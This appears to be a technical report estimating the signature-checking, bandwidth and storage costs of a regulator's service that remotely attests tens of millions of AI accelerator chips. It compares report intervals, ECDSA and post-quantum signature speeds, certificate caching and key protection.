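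Records from cloud companies could fill part of the gap. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a regulatory threshold, without seeing the customer's code. Software can also recognize training from power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are. Classifiers have identified it with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, although nobody has systematically tested them against companies trying to disguise their work. These methods need frequent measurements, but a server could record its power use every few seconds and send all the readings once an hour.

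One-minute reports are hard to justify for any of these purposes. They would suit an emergency stop, in which a regulator wanted to halt a dangerous system within minutes. The regulator would also have to react that quickly, so either software would have to make the decision or people with authority to shut down a data center would have to be on duty around the clock.

### How cloud companies time their own checks

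Operators of large computing fleets already attest their servers, often when specific events occur. In Microsoft's Azure cloud, a service in each cluster examines a server's startup log before the server may handle customer data. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* says that if someone tampers with a server in the data center, the service flags it "upon the next attestation." Microsoft gives no schedule for repeating the check.

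Google attests machines at several defined points, including just before its job scheduler assigns work. The scheduler challenges the machine's security chips and compares their signed measurements with a policy for that machine, according to Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024). If the machine passes, it receives short-lived credentials for the job. If it fails, Google gives it no customer work and tries to reinstall its software automatically.

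This arrangement depends on Google controlling both the scheduler and the machines. A regulator would have to trust the company under inspection to announce each job. Checking only at the start of jobs would also leave long gaps, because a training run can occupy the same chips for months. Reports at fixed intervals, even infrequent ones, would limit both problems.

Keylime (2026) is an open-source attestation system that began at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. By default, its verifier polls each machine for a new signed report every two seconds. Keylime can monitor the programs and files a server uses after startup, which may change at any moment, so polling is more useful for Keylime than for a service that checks only firmware.

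Applying these habits to 40 million chips gives very different report rates. The weekly restarts and ten daily jobs are assumptions.

| Pattern | When each chip reports | Reports per second |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | At startup, once a week | 66 |
| Fleet Intelligence | Every 24 hours | 463 |
| Google | Before each of ten jobs a day | 4,630 |
| Keylime | Every two seconds | 20 million |

Keylime's default would produce reports at 1,800 times the rate of the reference case. That rate is practical for an operator polling its own machines over a local network, but it is a poor model for a national service.

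### Attestation and telemetry

Fleet Intelligence sends telemetry (routine measurements such as temperature, power use and errors) much more often than attestations. By default, it exports health data every minute and a machine inventory every hour. At eight chips to a machine, a fleet of 40 million chips would send about 83,000 health messages a second, compared with 463 attestation reports.

A regulator should not treat telemetry and attestation reports as equivalent evidence. Nvidia's *Architecture* shows telemetry passing from the GPU through the driver and monitoring software on the host computer before it reaches the agent. The owner controls that computer and could alter the data on the way. An attestation report also passes through the host, but any alteration would invalidate the GPU's signature.

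The same caution applies to data that looks authenticated. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, the agent sends a signal with each export to show that it is running. This signal doesn't prove that a particular GPU is present. Customers can also request an inventory report signed with Nvidia's certificate. The signature proves that Nvidia issued the report, but the accuracy of the inventory still depends on the data the machine supplied.

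Telemetry could become stronger evidence without a new public-key signature on every message. When a chip attests, it and the verifier can agree on a secret session key. The chip then uses the key to attach a short authentication code to each message, which takes the verifier far less work to check than a signature. The key has to stay inside the chip, because an owner who obtained it could authenticate false readings.

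Keylime has a related experimental mode in which a machine proves that it holds its key and receives a token to present when it submits evidence. The session lasts 180 seconds by default, and each attestation can extend it. The machine doesn't have to prove its identity again for each request, but Keylime still has to check the signed evidence.

A useful schedule for a regulator would be a full attestation once a day and after every restart, with short authenticated messages in between. If the chip erased its session key whenever it restarted, an unbroken series of messages would show that it had not restarted since its last attestation and so had not loaded different firmware at startup. This would give the regulator most of the benefit of frequent attestation with a much smaller verification load. Current GPUs would probably need new firmware to work this way with an outside verifier.

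Some facts don't need regular reporting. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* separates recurring telemetry from descriptions of the machine, which the agent collects once or when they change. A regulator could collect serial numbers and hardware models the same way.

### How fast a chip can sign

It seems a chip could easily report every minute. *EnclaveX* gives a time of 1.16 seconds for a complete attestation, so one report a minute would take up 1.9% of the time and one an hour 0.03%. The burden on the GPU is smaller, because the signature accounts for only part of those 1.16 seconds.

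The effect of signing on the GPU's other work is less certain. Nvidia says the Fleet Intelligence agent has a low footprint but doesn't give a signing time or a measured effect on running jobs. The effect should be slight, because small control processors on the GPU handle security tasks separately from the cores that do the AI calculations.

Even a brief pause in one chip can delay a large training run, because thousands of chips work in step and wait for the slowest. In the worst case, each attestation would stop a GPU for the full 1.16 seconds. If 100,000 chips then reported hourly at staggered times, about 32 would be paused at any moment, and a job using all of them would almost always be waiting for at least one. If they all reported together, the job would lose just over a second an hour, but the verifier would receive 100,000 reports at once. A regulator should therefore have the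 pause measured before requiring staggered reports during training runs.

### Report rates for the three intervals

Daily reports are frequent enough for most diversion and firmware checks. Hourly reports suit the largest training sites and provide a cautious planning case for the whole fleet, while one-minute reports serve as a stress test. With one report per chip and arrivals spread evenly, the three fleet sizes produce these rates in reports per second:

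| Chips | Daily | Hourly | Every minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 116 | 2,778 | 166,667 |
| 40 million | 463 | 11,111 | 666,667 |
| 200 million | 2,315 | 55,556 | 3,333,333 |

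## The computing needed to check the signatures

Checking the signatures in the reference case would keep two to ten processor cores busy, depending on how many earlier results the verifier can reuse. An ordinary server has more cores than that. The rest of the service, such as parsing reports and updating a database, probably takes more computing than the signatures do, but a generous estimate for the whole service is still under 200 cores.

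### The signatures behind one verdict

A verifier with no stored results would check about 31 signatures to verify one Nvidia GPU. The developer clauverjat (2024) posted a log of one complete verification, *Output of nvtrust/guest_tools/attestation_sdk/tests/SmallCombinedTest.py*. In it, Nvidia's software validated three certificate chains and looked up the revocation status of each. The chains were for the GPU, the reference values for the driver, and the reference values for the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU.

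Gu and colleagues intercepted the certificates in the GPU's chain and found five, which give the verifier four links to check. Nvidia names the three chains in its list of findings but does not give their lengths. For its BlueField-3 data-processing unit, Nvidia shows a chain with six levels.

The certificate chains for the reference files probably have four levels each. Nvidia numbers the levels in its certificates' names, and a sample in its *API Documentation* shows a certificate issued by one at level 3. With four levels, each file requires four signature checks, three for the links between certificates and one for the file itself.

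Revocation responses add the most checks. Each response has its own signature and comes with the certificate of the server that signed it, so the verifier must check two signatures per response. The GPU's chain and the two reference chains need three responses each. The GPU's attestation certificate probably doesn't need one, because the GPU issues that certificate itself and Nvidia's service would have no record of it.

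| Item | Signature checks | Who shares it | How long the result stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 1 | Nobody | It doesn't |
| Attestation certificate | 1 | One GPU | Until the GPU presents a new one |
| Device identity certificate | 1 | One GPU | Until revocation |
| Two intermediate certificates | 2 | Many GPUs | Until revocation |
| Revocation responses for the GPU's chain | 6 | One is for a single GPU, two are for many | Up to 24 hours |
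| Driver and VBIOS reference files | 2 | All GPUs with the same versions | Until Nvidia replaces the file |
| Certificate chains for those files | 6 | All GPUs with the same versions | Until expiry or revocation |
| Revocation responses for those chains | 12 | All GPUs with the same versions | Up to 24 hours |
| **Total** | **31** | | |

### What the verifier can store

GPU certificates almost never expire. In a sample verdict from Intel, the certificate chains for two Blackwell GPUs expire on the last day of the year 9999, while the chains for their reference files expire in late 2027. A verifier can therefore check a GPU's identity certificate once and reuse the result for the life of the chip, as long as it continues to check for revocation.

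The verifier must check a GPU's attestation certificate again after each firmware update, because the update gives the GPU a new attestation key. The BlueField-3 creates its last two certificates afresh at every restart, so the verifier must check those again too. These repeat checks add little to the load. If 40 million GPUs restarted once a week and each needed one new check, the verifier would do 66 extra checks a second.

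Reference files need even less computing. If the fleet used 500 different files, each needing ten checks, and the verifier repeated every check daily, that would be 5,000 checks, which one core could do in less than a second.

Nvidia's sample revocation response is valid for 24 hours, and the caching tool described in Nvidia's *OCSP Client* stores a response until it expires or reaches an earlier limit set by the operator. Refreshing the responses for 40 million identity certificates once a day would add 463 checks a second. With the restarts, the total in the reference case would be 11,640 checks a second, or about 1.05 per report.

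Storing responses weakens security. Nvidia's software can put a nonce in each revocation request to ensure the answer is fresh, and a stored answer can't match a new nonce. A regulator that reused answers might accept a revoked chip for up to a day. For most purposes that seems tolerable, since the regulator could also keep its own list of chips to reject and update it immediately.

The verifier could avoid most of the requests by using a certificate revocation list, which lists all the certificates an issuer has revoked. It could download the list once and look up every chip locally. Nvidia already publishes these lists for some products. IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api* reproduces a certificate for network-adapter reference values that includes the address of a revocation list. If Nvidia offered the same for GPU identities, a few signed lists could replace 40 million responses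 a day.

Without stored results, every report would trigger nine revocation requests and two downloads. In the reference case, Nvidia's servers would receive 100,000 requests and 22,222 downloads a second. Storing results thus matters more for Nvidia's services than for the regulator's processors. Nvidia's product for this situation, Trust Outpost, runs on the customer's premises and stores reference values and revocation data. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as suitable for "high-scale deployments" but does not state its throughput.

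A sensible planning range is one to six signature checks per report. A verifier needs one check if it has stored all the other results for that GPU. It needs six if it also rechecks the four links and obtains a fresh revocation response for the GPU's identity certificate each time, but stores the certificate of the server that signs those responses.

### How fast a core checks ECDSA signatures

Nvidia's certificates and revocation responses use ECDSA with P-384, a standard elliptic curve with 384-bit numbers. Nvidia (2025) lists the same curve for measurements from its network devices. Speeds vary with the software. In *p384-ecdsa-verify/aws-lc-rs*, a benchmark of Amazon's open-source AWS-LC library, one check takes 147 microseconds on an x86-64 processor, so a core can do about 6,800 a second. The same benchmark takes 154 microseconds on Arm. Neither result includes the processor model.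 In *p384-ecdsa-verify/graviola*, a benchmark of the Graviola library, one check takes 204 microseconds on Arm.

eBATS's *Measurements of public-key signature systems on one machine* (2026) names its processor, an Intel Core i3-1215U laptop chip, and reports much slower P-384 code. One check takes 2.01 million processor cycles, which would be 671 microseconds at 3 GHz. Most of that difference must come from the software, because a laptop core of that generation isn't several times slower than a server core. Updates to a library can also matter a great deal. On Amazon's Graviton 3 processor, AWS measured an improvement of up to 260% in ECDSA verification between two versions of its cryptography software for Java.

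With AWS-LC, signing is faster than verifying: *p384-ecdsa-sign/aws-lc-rs* gives 61 microseconds on x86-64, and the Arm run of *p384-ecdsa-sign/aws-lc-rs* gives 62. The reason is in the mathematics. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, where G is a fixed point on the curve and dG means G added to itself d times. To sign a message with hash z, the signer:

1. picks a secret random number k and computes the point kG;
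2. takes r from that point's x-coordinate;
3. computes s = (z + rd) ÷ k, using arithmetic modulo the number of points that multiples of G can reach.

The signature is the pair (r, s). The verifier computes (z ÷ s)G + (r ÷ s)Q and accepts the signature if the x-coordinate of the result gives r. For a correctly generated signature, (z + rd) ÷ s equals k, so the result is kG, the point from which r was computed.

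Signing needs one multiplication of G. Since G never changes, a library can prepare a table of its multiples in advance and save most of the work. Verification also multiplies Q, which differs from one GPU to the next, so the library has no table for it.

Verification isn't always slower than signing. In eBATS's results, P-384 verification takes 2.01 million cycles and signing takes 2.26 million, although with the smaller P-256 curve, verification takes 2.3 times as many cycles as signing. The P-384 code there probably lacks a fast table for G. Signing code also has to keep its timing from revealing the secret k, while verification code handles only public numbers and can take shortcuts.

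### If the chips move to ML-DSA

Post-quantum signatures would make the checks faster. *Evaluating Post-Quantum and Hybrid Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) measured 66 microseconds to verify an ML-DSA-65 signature and 106 microseconds for the stronger ML-DSA-87. The security level of ML-DSA-65 roughly corresponds to that of P-384. Signing took 251 microseconds with ML-DSA-65 and 305 with ML-DSA-87.

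| Scheme | Software and processor | Verify (µs) | Checks per core per second | Sign (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | AWS-LC, x86-64 | 147 | 6,806 | 61 |
| ECDSA P-384 | AWS-LC, Arm | 154 | 6,508 | 62 |
| ECDSA P-384 | eBATS, Core i3-1215U, converted at 3 GHz | 671 | 1,489 | 753 |
| Dilithium3, the basis of ML-DSA-65 | eBATS, Core i3-1215U, converted at 3 GHz | 40 | 25,279 | 80 |
| ML-DSA-65 | *Evaluating Post-Quantum and Hybrid Signatures for Blockchains* | 66 | 15,152 | 251 |
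| ML-DSA-87 | *Evaluating Post-Quantum and Hybrid Signatures for Blockchains* | 106 | 9,434 | 305 |

Signing with ML-DSA is slower than verifying because the signer often has to start again. The signer holds a secret vector s of small numbers and a public matrix A. For each attempt, it picks a random vector y, hashes the message with the leading digits of Ay to get a challenge c, and computes z = y + cs. If the numbers in z are too large, they could reveal something about s, so the signer discards the attempt and picks a new y. The verifier does one calculation, which takes roughly as much work as one signing attempt, to confirm that z and c fit the message and the public key.

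These retries also make signing times unpredictable. On a small 125 MHz microcontroller, *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (2026) measured an average of 257 milliseconds to sign with ML-DSA-65, but the slowest runs took nearly a second. Verification took 72 milliseconds with almost no variation. *OpenSSL Performance Benchmark* (2026) describes the variation in signing times as a concern for busy systems that need quick responses. For attestation, it would mostly affect the GPUs, which do the signing, while the regulator's verifier would do the faster and more predictable work of checking signatures.

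During a transition, chips might sign each report with both schemes so that the report stays secure if either scheme fails. Checking both signatures would take about 213 microseconds, the sum of the AWS-LC time for P-384 and the ML-DSA-65 time. At six checks per report, the reference case would need 15 cores.

### Core counts and cost

The reference case requires 66,667 signature checks a second at six checks per report, or 11,111 at one check per report. At a cautious 2,000 checks per core per second, these rates need 34 and 6 cores respectively. At AWS-LC's measured speed on x86-64, they need 10 and 2. With the slower code in eBATS's test, they would need 45 and 8 cores running at 3 GHz.

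The table applies AWS-LC's speed to the larger scenarios. The last column shows what would happen if the verifier stored nothing at all.

| Fleet and interval | Reports per second | Cores, 1 check per report | Cores, 6 checks | Cores, 31 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million, hourly | 11,111 | 2 | 10 | 51 |
| 200 million, hourly | 55,556 | 9 | 49 | 254 |
| 40 million, every minute | 666,667 | 98 | 588 | 3,037 |
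| 200 million, every minute | 3,333,333 | 490 | 2,939 | 15,184 |

Cloud prices vary with the provider, the processor and the length of the contract. At an assumed 10 cents per core-hour, a deliberately high figure, a core costs $876 a year, and the ten cores for the reference case would cost $8,760. Checking 200 million chips that report every minute, with six checks per report, would cost about $2.6 million a year. Even the most wasteful case in the table, with 31 checks per report, would cost $13 million a year, or less than 7 cents per chip.

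### The rest of the work

These figures cover only signature arithmetic. For each report, a working service must also accept a connection, parse the data, match the nonce, look up the chip, apply the regulator's policy, store the result and perhaps sign a verdict.

For every new encrypted connection, the verifying server must make its own signature and agree on a session key. Sending several GPUs' reports in one request reduces this work. Intel's service accepts evidence from up to eight GPUs per request. If every eight-GPU server grouped its reports this way, the servers would open 1,389 connections a second in the reference case.

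The choice of post-quantum scheme could affect how much computing is needed. *Signature Placement in Post-Quantum TLS Certificate Hierarchies* (2026) found that connections still took little computing with ML-DSA certificates. Server computing took up almost all of the connection time when the server's own certificate used SLH-DSA, a post-quantum scheme built from hash functions. *Evaluating Post-Quantum and Hybrid Signatures for Blockchains* reported a signing time of 279 milliseconds for one version of SLH-DSA. At that speed, signing for 1,389 connections a second would occupy 388 cores, compared with less than one for ML-DSA-65. A regulator should keep SLH-DSA for certificates whose keys rarely sign anything.

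The verifier has to store each nonce until the report arrives or the nonce expires. If nonces last five minutes and each record takes 100 bytes, the reference case has 3.3 million nonces outstanding at a time, which take up 333 MB of memory. The verifier could avoid storing them by calculating each nonce from the chip's serial number, the current time and a secret key, then repeating the calculation when the report arrives.

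The verifier has to decode the report, hash it and compare its 64 measurement records with the reference values. These are small jobs for a modern processor. Writing the software is harder, because Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips would each need their own parser and rules.

For each report, the verifier reads and updates the chip's record in a database. At 1 kB per chip, the records for 40 million chips take up 40 GB, which fits in one server's memory. Writing 11,111 updates a second to permanent storage is harder, but the service can group them.

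A regulator needs to sign a verdict that is also an operating license the chip has to check, but not one that it only records in its own database. With P-384 and AWS-LC, signing 11,111 verdicts a second takes less than one core.

Published measurements cover only the signature times, so the other entries in this budget are assumptions.

| Work per report | Core time (µs) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the report's signature | 147 | Measured with AWS-LC |
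| Revocation and restart checks, averaged | 7 | 0.05 checks per report |
| Signing the verdict | 61 | Measured with AWS-LC |
| Connection setup | 50 | Assumed 400 µs, shared by eight GPUs |
| Issuing and matching the nonce | 20 | Assumed |
| Decoding, hashing and comparing measurements | 100 | Assumed |
| Applying the policy | 100 | Assumed |
| Reading and updating the database | 400 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **885** | |

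At just under a millisecond per report, the reference case needs about ten cores, and checking the report's signature is only a sixth of the work. The objection is therefore correct that counting only signature arithmetic could understate the computing by a factor of six when the verifier reuses stored results, but the total is still small.

End-to-end measurements give some idea of how wrong the assumptions could be. Application attestation in *EnclaveX* took an average of 15 milliseconds. In that time, software measured a program, signed the result and sent it to a separate service, which checked it against a policy. The standard deviation was ten times the average, so a few slow runs may account for much of the average. The service used Ed25519, a faster signature scheme than P-384. Signing and checking with P-384 instead would add about 1.4 milliseconds with the slow code in eBATS's test.

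Fifteen milliseconds of processor time per report is a generous allowance, because the measurement includes the sender's work and any time spent waiting. With that allowance, the reference case would need 167 cores.

| Fleet and interval | Cores at 1 ms per report | Cores at 15 ms per report | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million, daily | 1 | 7 | $900 to $6,000 |
| 40 million, hourly | 12 | 167 | $11,000 to $146,000 |
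| 200 million, hourly | 56 | 834 | $49,000 to $731,000 |
| 40 million, every minute | 667 | 10,000 | $584,000 to $8.8 million |
| 200 million, every minute | 3,334 | 50,000 | $2.9 million to $44 million |

*EnclaveX* measured 1.16 seconds for a complete attestation, including the company's side of the work. As an extreme upper bound, if a regulator's processors were busy for all of that time, the reference case would need 12,900 cores, costing about $11 million a year. More realistically, about 12,900 exchanges would be in progress at any moment, and at 1 MB of memory each, they would take up 13 GB.

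For hourly reporting, salaries would probably cost more than computing. A service that can restrict the use of hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars needs engineers on call around the clock, and even $146,000 would pay for few of them.

### Redundancy

A regulator would run such a service on more than the minimum number of cores. Suppose it had three sites, each able to handle the entire fleet using half its cores, leaving some room for surges. It would need six times the minimum, or 72 to 1,002 cores for the reference case, at a cost of $63,000 to $878,000 a year.

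Sites also have to share information. If one site issues a nonce and then fails, another site can't recognize the report that comes back unless it has a copy of the nonce or the secret key to recalculate it. Sharing the key is simpler because the sites then don't need to exchange thousands of nonces a second. They would still have to send each other changes to the chip registry.

Extra sites don't help when an outside service fails. If Nvidia's verifier is unavailable, Intel's service returns an error instead of a verdict. Long delays can cause the nonce to expire. Intel recommends that customers build in retries, which add to the load. A regulator with its own verifier and stored reference files could continue through a short outage at Nvidia, but its revocation responses would all expire within 24 hours. It would then have to either accept expired responses or fail every chip.

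If all the sites run the same program, a software error can affect them all at once. A second, independently written verifier could recheck every failed report before the regulator acted on it. If one report in a thousand failed, it would handle only 11 reports a second. Rechecking only failed reports would catch false alarms but not false approvals, so the second verifier should also recheck some of the reports that passed.

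### Protecting the verifier's keys

Anyone who copied the key that signs verdicts could approve any chip, including one smuggled abroad. The usual protection is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs data without releasing the key. These devices can sign only at a limited rate, so it makes sense not to send them every verdict.

Giving each verifying server a temporary key would reduce the signing module's work. The module signs a certificate for that key once a day, and a thief who copied the key could use it only until the certificate expired. Alternatively, the service can combine verdicts in a hash tree. It hashes each verdict, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains for the module to sign. With 11,111 verdicts in a batch, each chip needs the shared signature and 14 other hashes to prove that its verdict was included. The module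 would make one signature a second, a rate low enough even for SLH-DSA.

Neither method stops an intruder who controls the server and asks the module to sign a false verdict. The regulator could reduce that risk by requiring two separately managed verifiers to agree before the module signs. This would double the computing, to at most 334 cores for one site in the reference case.

Stored results need protection too. An intruder who added a false root certificate, or marked a forged certificate as already checked, could get fake chips approved without stealing any key. To detect this, the regulator could recheck every GPU's chain once a week against a root certificate kept offline. For 40 million GPUs with four links each, that is 160 million checks a week, which would take one core about six and a half hours and cost 65 cents.

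## Network traffic and storage

In the reference case, the verifier receives 111 MB of reports a second (0.9 Gbit/s), less than a tenth of the capacity of a 10 Gbit/s internet connection. Storage takes more planning, because the reports add up to 9.6 TB a day and 3.5 PB (3,500 TB) a year if the regulator keeps them all. The traffic and storage estimates are based on an assumed report size of 10 kB.

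### The size of one report

Nvidia's *Collecting and Verifying Evidence* lists three parts of a GPU's evidence: a signed attestation report, a certificate chain, and details such as the GPU's architecture and versions. The attestation report follows the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a device-attestation standard from the industry body DMTF.

Nvidia's programming interface limits these sizes. It reserves 8,192 bytes for the attestation report and 4,096 for a second report that may be absent (*cuda.bindings.nvml.ConfComputeGpuAttestationReport*), plus 5,120 bytes for the attestation certificate chain (*cuda.bindings.nvml.ConfComputeGpuCertificate*). Real evidence is probably smaller, since programmers usually reserve more space than they need. The table's estimate is based on the sizes of the evidence's parts, assuming a 48-byte SHA-384 hash for each of the 64 measurements that Gu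 and colleagues found.

| Part | Bytes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 64 measurements at 55 bytes each | 3,520 | A 48-byte hash and 7 bytes of SPDM labels |
| Driver and firmware identifiers | 500 | Assumed |
| Nonces and message headers | 80 | SPDM format |
| Signature | 96 | ECDSA P-384 |
| Five certificates at 700 bytes each | 3,500 | Assumed |
| Packet headers and a share of connection setup | 700 | Assumed |
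| **Total in binary form** | **8,396** | |
| Extra for sending the evidence as text | 2,565 | A third of the first five rows |
| **Total as text** | **10,961** | |

Web services usually exchange text, and encoding binary data as text makes it larger. Nvidia's *Attest GPU V3*, which describes requests to the company's cloud verifier, specifies the nonce as 64 hexadecimal characters, twice the length of the 32 bytes they represent. Base64, the usual encoding for longer data, adds only a third to the size.

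The 10 kB assumption lies between the two totals, so it holds reasonably well for today's GPUs. In the worst case, a GPU would fill every buffer, including the one for the second report. Its evidence would then take about 24 kB as text, and traffic in the reference case would rise to 2.1 Gbit/s, which is still tolerable.

The verifier fetches reference files and revocation responses from Nvidia separately, so they don't count toward the report's size. At an assumed 2 kB each, refreshing one revocation response per chip per day would add 80 GB of downloads, less than 1% of the volume of the day's reports. A verifier that stored nothing would download nine responses per report, totaling 18 kB, more than the report itself.

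Smaller devices send less data, but certificates make up a larger share of it. Nvidia's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* lists values totalling 767 bytes for one network adapter, plus one field of unstated length. Labels, nonces and a signature bring the total to about 1.3 kB, and a six-level certificate chain would add 4.2 kB. If every other device in the 72-GPU rack described earlier sent as much as this adapter, requiring reports from all 261 devices instead of only the GPUs would multiply the traffic by 2.9 and the number of reports by 3.6. The device count may be too low, since one piece of equipment can contain several attesters. Nvidia lists separate attesters for a switch system's management controller, its programmable chip and its processor's startup firmware, each with its own certificate chain.

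### Traffic on the network

Data centers commonly buy connections of 10 or 100 Gbit/s. At 10 kB per report, one 100 Gbit/s link could carry the traffic in every scenario except 200 million chips reporting every minute.

| Fleet and interval | Average traffic | Share of a 100 Gbit/s link | Data per day | Data per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million, daily | 37 Mbit/s | 0.04% | 0.4 TB | 146 TB |
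| 40 million, hourly | 0.9 Gbit/s | 0.9% | 9.6 TB | 3.5 PB |
| 200 million, hourly | 4.4 Gbit/s | 4.4% | 48 TB | 17.5 PB |
| 40 million, every minute | 53 Gbit/s | 53% | 576 TB | 210 PB |
| 200 million, every minute | 267 Gbit/s | 267% | 2.9 PB | 1,051 PB |

The companies that own the chips would hardly notice the traffic. A chip that sends 10 kB an hour averages 22 bit/s, so a site with 100,000 chips uses 2.2 Mbit/s, less than many home connections can carry.

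Network prices depend on the location and the size of the contract, and large cloud providers generally don't charge for incoming data. At an assumed $1 a month per Mbit/s, which is high for a large buyer, the connection would cost about $11,000 a year in the reference case. For the same fleet, it would cost $440 a year with daily reports and $640,000 with reports every minute. A regulator would want at least two connections from different suppliers, which would double these amounts.

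Telemetry could easily use more bandwidth than attestation. The 83,000 health messages a second from 40 million chips would exceed the traffic from hourly attestation if they averaged more than 1.3 kB each. A regulator that wants both should plan bandwidth for each separately.

### What post-quantum signatures add

A move to post-quantum signatures would increase the size of a report about fivefold. Each ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627 bytes and each public key 2,592, according to *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026). A GPU's evidence has six signatures, one on the report and one on each of the five certificates. It also has five public keys, one in each certificate:

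6 × 4,627 + 5 × 2,592 = 40,722 bytes

Adding these 41 kB to a 10 kB report gives 51 kB. The reference case would then produce 4.5 Gbit/s of traffic, or 49 TB a day and almost 18 PB a year. Sending the new signatures and keys as text would make them a third larger.

Other schemes make different trade-offs. The signature sizes for Falcon and SLH-DSA come from *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (2026).

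| Scheme | Signature (bytes) | Public key (bytes) | Six signatures and five keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 | 97 | 1.1 kB |
| Falcon-512 | 656 | 897 | 8.4 kB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 | 1,952 | 30 kB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 2,592 | 41 kB |
| SLH-DSA-128, small version | 7,856 | 32 | 47 kB |
| SLH-DSA-128, fast version | 17,088 | 32 | 103 kB |

Falcon-512 is attractive for its small size, but it has a lower security level than either version of ML-DSA. Its signing procedure also uses floating-point arithmetic to draw random numbers from a bell curve, which is awkward for the small security processor in a GPU. Verifying an ML-DSA signature takes less computing time than verifying a P-384 one.

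A typical web certificate chain also grows, to about 17.5 kB with ML-DSA-65, which is 32 times its present size with a compact elliptic-curve scheme, according to *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core*. The paper also cites problems that large signatures have caused in telecom networks, such as fragmented packets and equipment that can't handle them. Some of these problems could affect chip reports too, although an hourly report can tolerate a slow connection.

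### Deadlines and support in devices

CNSA 2.0, the US government's rule set for national security systems, specifies ML-DSA-87 for general-purpose signatures, so it is sensible to plan for signatures of that size. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported on December 2 that the National Security Agency had told operators to speed up their migration ahead of a January 1 deadline. Officials see no immediate threat, but researchers expect attacks to improve. Otto argues that readiness now depends on being able to change algorithms rather than on trusting any one of them. A verifier should therefore accept several schemes and avoid fixed limits on signature length.

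Civilian agencies have longer, under deadlines set by an executive order signed in June 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing—and guard against its use*). Within days, the White House budget office told agencies to migrate in phases and submit their plans (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a roadmap aligned with the order in October (Dille, 2026, *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*). The transition deadline is 2031 (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

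These rules would presumably apply to a federal agency's verifier, but not directly to a private company's GPUs. Even so, a GPU installed at the end of 2026 with a five-year life would be in service until the end of 2031, so a regulator would probably have to accept P-384 reports up to the deadline.

Device standards have added post-quantum signatures sooner than the devices have. *SPDM 1.4 Features* (DMTF, 2025) says that version 1.4 of DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), published in May 2025, supports ML-DSA and SLH-DSA at every security level. A device can hold separate sets of certificates for different algorithms. DMTF (2025) and partners such as PCI-SIG, which maintains the standard for connecting GPUs to servers, have also aligned their work with CNSA 2.0. Milburn (2026) reported in *New TPM 2.0 specification aims to enhance security against quantum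 threats* that the April 2026 version of the TPM standard, which covers servers' security chips, added ML-DSA as an option.

Nvidia still lists SPDM 1.1 for its network devices, even the ConnectX-9 adapter and the NVLink6 switch chip, and its December 2025 documentation gives P-384 as the only signature algorithm. Supporting ML-DSA-87 would also require changes to the GPU software, because a single certificate contains 7,219 bytes of signature and key, more than the 5,120 bytes that Nvidia's interface reserves for the whole certificate chain.

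SPDM 1.4 has no hybrid mode, so a device can't negotiate a traditional and a post-quantum signature in the same exchange. A regulator that wanted both during the transition would have to ask for two reports, about 60 kB in total. A firmware update also wouldn't fully protect existing GPUs. New firmware might be able to create an ML-DSA key, but the GPU's built-in P-384 identity key would still have to sign it, and a quantum computer could forge that signature. A regulator could avoid the problem by registering an ML-DSA key for each GPU while P-384 is still secure, provided the GPU can keep the key through later updates.

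### Sending the certificate chain once

A GPU's certificates rarely change, so it can send them once and refer to them afterwards. The procedure would work like this:

1. At enrollment, the chip sends its full chain. The verifier checks it, stores it and computes a 48-byte hash of it.
2. In each later report, the chip sends the hash instead of the chain.
3. If the verifier recognizes the hash, it uses the stored attestation key to check the report's signature. Otherwise, it asks for the full chain.

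SPDM already supports part of this procedure. Nvidia lists GET_DIGESTS and GET_CERTIFICATE as separate commands, so the computer reading a device can request the hash of its certificate chain and download the chain only if the hash has changed. But Nvidia's cloud verifier requires a certificate with every piece of evidence, so a regulator would need its own request format.

With ML-DSA-87 and a stored certificate chain, a report takes about 8.8 kB in binary form before connection overhead, slightly more than the 7.7 kB for today's evidence with all its certificates. Post-quantum signatures add 41 kB, but only the report's own 4.6 kB signature is still sent every time.

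Sending each chip's certificate chain for the first time adds little traffic. A five-certificate chain with ML-DSA-87 takes about 39 kB. If every chip resent the whole chain after a weekly restart, this would add an average of 230 bytes to each hourly report. A device may need to send only part of the chain. Nvidia's *BlueField-3 Certificates* explains that the top three of that device's certificates come with its software image, so many devices would share them. Storing the two certificates unique to each GPU would take about 620 GB for 40 million GPUs, which fits on one large drive.

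Researchers are also trying to shrink the certificate chain. *Network Impact of Post-Quantum Certificate Chain sizes on Time to First Byte* (2026) examines Merkle tree certificates, which replace the intermediate certificates with a proof of about 0.7 to 1 kB that the device's certificate belongs to a signed batch. Merkle tree certificates could help websites, which often serve browsers that have not connected before. A regulator receives attestations from the same chips every hour, so it would save little more by adopting them.

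Removing the signature from most reports saves much more. *AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for industrial controllers. Each device shares a secret key with a central controller and attaches a 16-byte authentication code to an 83-byte record, which contains a single hash of the device's software state. The controller signs a summary of many records. In a test with 10,000 device identities, each report took 155 bytes, including its share of the summary. At that size, 40 million chips reporting hourly would together send less than 14 Mbit/s.

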